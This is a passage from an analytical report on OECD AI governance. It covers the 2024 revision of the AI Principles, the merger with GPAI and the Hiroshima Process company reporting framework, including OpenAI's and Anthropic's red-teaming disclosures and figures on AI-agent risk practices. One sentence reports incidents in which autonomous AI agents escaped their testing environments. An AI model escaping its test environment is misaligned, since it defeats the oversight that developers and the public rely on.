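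These clues suggest that the staff and the experts influenced the revision by supplying material, while governments brought concerns from the G7 and the summit and could approve or reject the result. None of the documents links a particular change to the Working Party's chair. Čorba may have played a large part in reaching agreement, but official texts rarely record that kind of work.

### Objections to the revised text

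Governments still have no legal duty to follow the Principles. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, and adhering countries are expected only to do their best. Čorba, Iida, Plonk and Perset consider this an advantage because it lets very different countries accept the same text. The definition partly supports their view, since it was non-binding but became part of binding European law within months. However, legislators needed a definition and could copy this one almost unchanged, while a general duty to respect fairness or privacy leaves them much more to decide.

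The revised text also contains many qualifications. Mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a dangerous system should exist "as appropriate", and the clause does not say who must provide them. If a hospital's diagnostic system begins to give dangerous advice, the hospital may be able to stop using it but not repair it, and the software company that could repair it may not know about the problem. A country applying the clause has to divide these duties itself. The clause on traceability is clearer because it assigns the duty to AI actors.

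One change may have weakened the protection of people whom AI harms. In 2019 the Principles tied "plain and easy-to-understand information" to a person's ability to challenge a decision. The 2024 text ties plain information to understanding an output, and only "where feasible and useful". People should still receive information that enables them to challenge an output, but it no longer has to be plain. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, describe the opposite change, from understanding to challenging. The 2019 wording, which the OECD quotes in its report to the Council, does not support their reading. However, the new text lists more kinds of information that companies should give, including the sources of a system's data.

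*Evolving with innovation* also defends the OECD's choice to avoid "ethics" as a heading, arguing that ethics vary between cultures and that terms such as fairness and transparency are more specific. This is convincing for transparency, since one can check whether a company has disclosed something, but less so for fairness, about which cultures also disagree.

They also claimed that the Principles address tangible problems such as cybersecurity, misuse and violations of privacy, while the OECD studies hypothetical scenarios separately. That describes most of the text well, but not the clause on overriding AI systems, which the OECD had justified partly by the risk of humans losing control. Many people would have called that risk hypothetical in May 2024, but it was less so by late 2026. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* refers to recent incidents in which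 autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. Adding the clause was a better decision than the authors' general defence of the Principles would suggest.

### What the merger with GPAI changed

The merger of July 2024 followed a failed negotiation over GPAI's secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members could not agree on a replacement and extended the arrangement for six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then proposed either keeping GPAI's structure but moving its secretariat out of the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024. Ministers approved the final plan by written procedure, under which silence by 28 June counted as consent.

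The partnership brought together 44 countries, the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Two more joined in February 2026. The European Union also takes part. All members have equal rights, whether or not they belong to the OECD. Those that do not already contribute to the OECD's core budget pay a fee. GPAI proposed setting it initially at €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 for the old secretariat.

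The merger gave the Working Party's chair a larger role, at least temporarily. The plan made the Slovak Republic, which chaired the Working Party, and India, which chaired GPAI, co-chairs of the new Plenary for the rest of 2024. It also combined the two bodies' steering countries. Three of GPAI's five already belonged to the Working Party's Bureau, so the combined group added only India and Serbia to the Bureau's members.

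The link between the two chairs was not permanent. The plan named Serbia as a co-chair for 2025 and left the Plenary to choose the other. Korea and Singapore hold the posts for 2026, according to Digital Today. A country outside the OECD can thus lead the partnership, but only the OECD Council can amend the Principles. The legal text assigns their review to the Digital Policy Committee, through the Working Party.

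The merger changed less for the experts than the word implies. GPAI contributed four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. ONE AI had six, on data and privacy, an AI index, risk and accountability, futures, incidents, and compute and climate. The Secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication, but in late 2026 the OECD's AI website still listed all four of GPAI's subjects beside most of ONE AI's. At least one group also kept its leaders. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi chaired the AI Futures group's meeting in Paris in November 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). The plan set no time limit on experts' membership, whereas ONE AI's experts had one-year terms.

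### Measuring what countries do

By May 2024, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the Principles, including the European Union. Endorsement is little evidence of what a government does afterwards, and for several years the OECD relied mainly on a survey in which national officials reported their AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 the survey's database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which 850 came from the European Union and the 46 countries that had endorsed the Principles. Forty-one of those countries had a national AI strategy.

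These numbers measure activity, so a government that announces ten small programmes adds more entries than one that passes a single effective law. Officials also have little reason to report failures. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD found "progress" on one principle after another, citing mostly examples of policies as evidence. It also acknowledged that few countries had ways to monitor and evaluate their own AI strategies.

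The OECD.AI Index now provides a more direct measure of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation. ONE AI had an expert group on the subject by June 2024. The indicators of national progress that Perset described in 2025 would suit such an index.

An index that scores countries principle by principle could show false progress when the OECD revises the Principles. Giardini and Fritz had sorted 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from AI rules around the world by the OECD principle each one served. When the OECD moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, they had to sort them again. Accountability's share rose by eight percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, although no country had changed its law. The Working Party's next report to the Council on the Principles is due by May 2029.

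## The Hiroshima Process reporting framework and who directs it

The Hiroshima reporting framework covers companies, whereas the OECD.AI Index measures what governments do. Organisations that build or use advanced AI publish their answers to OECD questions about how they manage its risks. The idea came from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, rather than from the OECD's own committees.

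*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the scheme to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a policy package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code lists 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. At first, the G7 had no system for checking whether developers followed it.

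### From a G7 request to a questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 members committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. Their Digital and Tech Working Group, under Italy's presidency, then asked the OECD to work out how to do this. According to the OECD, its Secretariat supported the drafting of a questionnaire, with advice from experts in business, academia, civil society and research institutes across the G7.

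Twenty organisations from 10 countries tried out the draft between 19 July and 6 September 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* reports that participants liked the coverage of important risks and the fit with international standards. They wanted fewer repetitive questions, clearer instructions, definitions of key terms and a closer match with other voluntary schemes. Some worried about what would happen to confidential information. The pilot mainly tested whether organisations could use the form, and it offered little evidence about whether their answers would be accurate.

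G7 ministers discussed the findings in Cernobbio on 15 October 2024. The Secretariat wrote the pilot report, and the Italian government prepared it for publication that December. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

### What organisations answer and what the OECD checks

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the form used in 2025, has 39 questions in seven sections:

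| Section | Questions | Example of what an organisation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests a model before release |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased models from theft |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes a model's limitations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
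| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 4 | Its research on making AI safer |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Its support for digital education |

Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, takes a yes or no answer. The others take free text of any length. The organisation writes the answers itself and ticks a box to confirm that they are accurate. The form has no space for a named executive to sign.

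In 2025 an organisation could take part if it was based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had endorsed the AI Principles. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It does not check whether the answers are true before publishing them in full. It also lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

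The OECD can ask an organisation for further information, which it does not publish. It can also remove an organisation from the list if it fails to report for more than a year, knowingly gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. The staff do not examine the substance of reports, so they would probably learn of a false answer only from an outsider, such as a journalist or a former employee.

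### One question and two answers

In question 1c of the 2025 form, developers had to describe how they test whether a system is fit to move beyond development. One example given on the form is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

In its five-paragraph reply in the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses both human and automated red-teaming and draws on a network of outside experts. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked with successive versions over several months. OpenAI also named outside bodies that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes, and linked to GPT-4o's system card, a technical document about the model's risks.

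OpenAI described its testing effort in detail but disclosed little about the results. It did not state in this answer how many serious flaws the testers found, which ones it fixed or what finding would have stopped the launch. In its answer to question 1a, OpenAI said that a model with a "High" score for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. Neither answer gives GPT-4o's scores, so readers have to look for them in the system card. The Secretariat's own rules required it only to confirm that OpenAI had answered and that the links worked.

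Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Most of the report's other answers do the same. The hub may well contain more than OpenAI's five paragraphs, so Anthropic may not have disclosed less overall. However, Anthropic can rewrite the hub at any time, so the OECD's copy of the report is a poor record of the company's practices in April 2025.

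### The first round, in 2025

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. Nine of the first 24 came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the 24 reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten, and one was a Korean school, Fayston Preparatory.

Perset and Fialho Esposito, two members of the Secretariat, analysed 20 of the reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), they found that large developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in contracts. The OECD (2025) also reported that many organisations were improving their methods, for example by using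 AI tools to understand how their models behave.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, interviewed people involved and surveyed 110 members of the AI community. Their group had some ties to the OECD, as it included Elham Tabassi, a former co-chair of the incidents group, and Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the organisation. They found that the reports varied from nine to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. About a third of the reports relied on references to their own earlier answers, which suggests that the OECD had not solved the repetition that pilot participants complained about.

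Few organisations gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their safety measures worked. Most did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form, because many of its questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?" and so invited general answers.

### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications and deploy them, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. Several questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. These changes closely match what Bogen and colleagues recommended in January. The OECD still does not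 verify the answers.

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. It added four more in November. The new format makes it easier to count practices, as the staff did for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, reports these early results:

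- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk throughout a system's life cycle.
- Eight assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach.

The last figure is probably the most important. A model that is fairly safe as a chatbot can do much more damage once a company connects it to its email and payment systems, and a test of the model alone would miss this. One business with fewer than ten employees checks what each AI tool could do without human action, so a whole-system assessment does not require a large staff. The other 18 organisations with agents may make such assessments but not describe them. The results come from volunteers, who are probably more careful than the average company.

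### Who directs the framework

G7 governments decided there should be a framework, and the country holding the presidency has influenced its timing and publicity. Japan began the Hiroshima Process, Italy oversaw the request to the OECD and the first pilot, and France hosted the launch of version 2.0. The presidency may also affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports published in October 2026 came from France, more than from any other country. According to the OECD, ministers of GPAI's member countries have also listed wider participation as a priority.

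The Secretariat runs the scheme from day to day. Its staff receive and publish the reports, and decide which results to highlight. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, the head of the AI division, wrote the first analysis of version 2.0 with her colleagues Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo. In the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026), they invited organisations to report by 15 January 2027 if they wanted to be included in a fuller study. The OECD had earlier set a deadline of 1 September 2026.

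Companies that fill in the form have also helped design it. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, and Microsoft belonged to the informal task force that developed it, as IT Brief Australia reported. Their experience is useful because they know which questions they can answer, but they also have an interest in questions that are easy to answer well. Even among the 17 organisations in the task force for the original version, fewer than half had submitted a report by the time Bogen and colleagues completed their study.

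Yoichi Iida is the main person linking the Hiroshima Process to the OECD's committees. A former official of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he chaired the Digital Policy Committee in May 2024 and still held the post in June 2025. That month he moderated a discussion at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). In his account, Japan proposed international talks on AI governance at the G7 and the OECD in 2016, which led to the AI Principles. After ChatGPT appeared, he said, "we started the discussion at G7 on Hiroshima process" to address the new risks of generative AI.

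Iida seems to have meant the Japanese government or the G7 by "we", and he did not describe his own part. He was well placed to bring the Process and the OECD together, because he came from the government that started the Process and chaired the OECD's digital committee the year the G7 asked the organisation to follow up on it. However, the OECD's summary of the pilot report credits the G7's working group, the Secretariat and outside experts, and does not mention the committee or its chair. Iida probably influenced the framework more through diplomacy than by shaping its text. It is not publicly clear whether he still chaired the committee in late 2026.

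Iida's former ministry has continued to promote the scheme. In February 2026 it held an event in New Delhi with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys on how voluntary reporting can complement national policies.

### Is voluntary reporting worth much?

The main objection is that reporting is voluntary and companies write their own reports, so a careless developer can stay out and a participating one can choose what to emphasise. Bogen and colleagues, who support the framework, warned that people might see it as a public relations exercise if they cannot tell how companies carry out the practices they describe.

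Supporters reply that a shared format makes companies easier to compare. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency are a serious obstacle, and that companies need a common language. The first round's reports were hard to compare, but version 2.0 is better, as the figures on agents show. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses.

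Joining the framework also takes little effort, at least for a company that already has written policies. This allowed a school and several tiny firms to take part alongside Google, though small firms may still find the form difficult because they have fewer staff to spare. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help an organisation clarify responsibilities and notice gaps in its policies, even if outsiders don't believe the report. But a report that takes little effort to produce is weak evidence of good practice.

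Another defence is that voluntary reports can work alongside national laws, and companies can probably reuse some of their answers when they deal with regulators. But the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. Laws may also influence the reports more than the reports influence how companies comply with laws. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that organisations in the first round cited EU legislation as a source of their AI policies. Some of the good practices in the reports may therefore exist because of binding law.

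To help readers judge the replies, the table covers nine prominent developers from eligible countries. It uses the OECD's register as of 30 November 2026 and the page counts that Bogen and colleagues compiled for 2025.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes |
| Google | 28 pages | Probably |
| Amazon | 23 pages | No, despite a pledge |
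| Anthropic | 10 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | None | Yes |
| Mistral | None | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | None | No |
| xAI | None | No |

Five of the nine reported in 2025, and probably five did in 2026. That is a respectable result for a scheme with no legal force, and those reporting include three of the most important developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has not filed a report, although Meta's Melinda Claybaugh called for a shift from writing principles to putting them into practice when she spoke on Iida's panel in 2025. Cost can hardly explain why the company stayed out. No Chinese developer has reported either, and China meets none of the 2025 conditions for eligibility.

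More than 50 organisations had promised by the launch of version 2.0 to complete a report, but only about 20 of them had published one by the end of November 2026. Others may still do so before the January deadline. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, about 16 had reported again. The other nine had reports more than a year old, which is grounds for removal from the OECD's list.

The framework is therefore more useful as a public collection of companies' statements than as a check on their behaviour. Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations disclose which parts of their reports independent auditors have reviewed, and what the auditors found. They also suggest that governments consider the quality of a company's report when they buy AI systems. A ministry choosing between two chatbots could favour the supplier that has published its test results. This would give companies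 such as Meta a commercial reason to take part, and give companies that already do a reason to answer questions with more than a link.
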